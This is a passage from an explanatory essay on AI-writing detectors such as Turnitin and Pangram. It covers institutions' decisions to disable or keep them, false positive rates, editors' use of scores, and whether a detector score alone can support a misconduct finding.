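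Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Its estimate of the possible harm was simple:

75,000 papers × 1% false positive rate = 750 papers wrongly flagged

Vanderbilt submitted the 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and the 1% false positive rate was Turnitin's own figure. ChatGPT came out only on November 30 of that year, so nearly all of the papers were presumably written by humans and the calculation is reasonable. But it counts wrongly labeled papers, and not all of them would have led to accusations.

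Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) gives other reasons. Turnitin had turned the feature on with less than a day's notice, at first offered no way to disable it, and did not explain in detail how it worked. Sending student work to another company's detector would raise privacy concerns. Vanderbilt also cited the bias against non-native writers that Liang and colleagues had found in other detectors.

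The University of Alabama dropped the tool in the same month. Its *Known Issue* (2023) says the tool became outdated very quickly because it checked only for an older version of ChatGPT. The University of British Columbia never turned the tool on. Its *Winter 2023 Update* (2023) points out that instructors could not show students the results, which made it harder for students to contest a mistaken flag.

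Turnitin has updated its detector many times since, so the complaint about age may no longer hold. Vanderbilt's objection to secrecy still has some merit, because Turnitin publishes only a general description of its method.

### What editors do with a score

Detectors have also spread through publishing. Johnston reported for NPR in October 2026 that editors were using imperfect detection tools to weed out machine-generated submissions (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*). Writers who said they had been falsely accused wondered what had triggered the result. A perplexity detector can show which words were predictable to its scoring model, as GLTR did with colours. A trained classifier combines far more features, so its makers may be unable to explain a result briefly.

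Pangram, a trained classifier, appears in many of the recent disputes. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reported that people credited the classifier with helping to end a lucrative book deal and with exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal.

When the detector Pangram labelled a prize story in the literary magazine Granta as AI-generated, the magazine and the Commonwealth Foundation both stood by it, according to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. They noted that AI detectors are imperfect, and the foundation said it was reviewing its selection process. Detectors do make mistakes, but that is a weak defence on its own because Pangram's false positives were very rare in independent audits, including on fiction. Drafts of the story would be better evidence.

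Writers on the newsletter platform Substack objected when the platform began offering Pangram's scans, and 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt* collects some of their complaints. Readers can also misunderstand an accurate result. deBoer writes in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that many people take "100% AI" to mean that the software is 100% confident, when it refers to the share of the text classified as AI-generated.

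The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, interviewed the journalist and researcher Alexios Mantzarlis about what a suspicious editor should do. He suggests checking a reporter's work with several detectors, but only as one part of the investigation. The editor should also compare the style with the reporter's older articles and talk to the reporter about how they write. Mantzarlis thinks detectors are least suitable for large institutions making important decisions at scale, which is the use that detector companies' business depends on.

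### The case for keeping them

People who defend detectors usually accept that the tools make mistakes but argue that not using them also does harm. The Authors Guild warns that a false positive can lose an author a contract and a reputation, but also that readers may lose trust in authors and publishers if machine-written work goes undetected. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be sure a person used AI, but he thought it would be "very counterproductive" if students learned that they could get away with using AI to earn top grades.

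Schools that keep using a detector tend to say they treat its results as a reason to talk to a student. An official in the Broward County, Florida, school district, which has more than 230,000 students, told NPR that the district uses Turnitin for "conversation and feedback, not grading" (*Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*, 2025).

In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne argues that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation, contrary to what critics assume. It says the tool looks for "highly predictable language patterns", which sounds like a perplexity detector, but it also says that Turnitin trained the tool on human and machine texts. Melbourne's student union, UMSU, disputes how well the safeguards work in practice. An inquiry can harm a student even if it ends without a finding, and UMSU describes panic and delayed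 investigations, including a student who received a formal accusation four months after submitting an essay.

A stronger argument for detectors is that banning them doesn't stop accusations. In a pending lawsuit against the University of Michigan, which GradPilot also lists, the student names no commercial detector. Instead, the student alleges that the instructor gave an AI program the student's own outline and treated the similarity of the result as proof. Tested detectors at least have known false positive rates for some kinds of text, but nobody knows the rate for a method like this.

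### Can a score settle a case?

Institutions differ on whether to use a score, but those in the table agree that a score isn't enough on its own. Turnitin advises against using its detector as the sole basis for action against a student. Michigan State University guidance quoted by GradPilot calls scores "potential indicators" and gives the same advice. RNZ (2025) reported that, according to a deputy vice-chancellor at Australian Catholic University, any 2024 case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence "was dismissed immediately". About a quarter of all misconduct referrals there were dismissed.

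| Institution | Can a score start an inquiry? | Can it support a finding? | Is it enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin's advice to schools | yes | with other evidence | no |
| University of Melbourne | yes, but not automatically | as one piece of evidence | no |
| Michigan State University | as a potential indicator | with other evidence | no |
| Australian Catholic University, 2024 | yes | with other evidence | no |
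| Broward County schools | as a reason for a conversation | not used for grading | no |
| Vanderbilt University, 2023 | no | no | no |

These rules are stricter than the usual standard of proof, which Adelphi's code and the Minnesota panel both used, that misconduct was more likely than not. A flag from an accurate detector can meet that standard by itself if enough students cheat. But a university rarely knows how many students cheat, or how often the detector would flag work the accused student wrote alone.

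A ban on relying on the score alone also protects a student only if the other evidence is independent of the score. A teacher who has seen "100%" may be less convinced by the essay's voice, and a panel that expects a confession may mistake a student's remark about synonyms for one. A university could reduce this risk by asking someone who hasn't seen the score to judge the essay, the drafts and the student's explanation.
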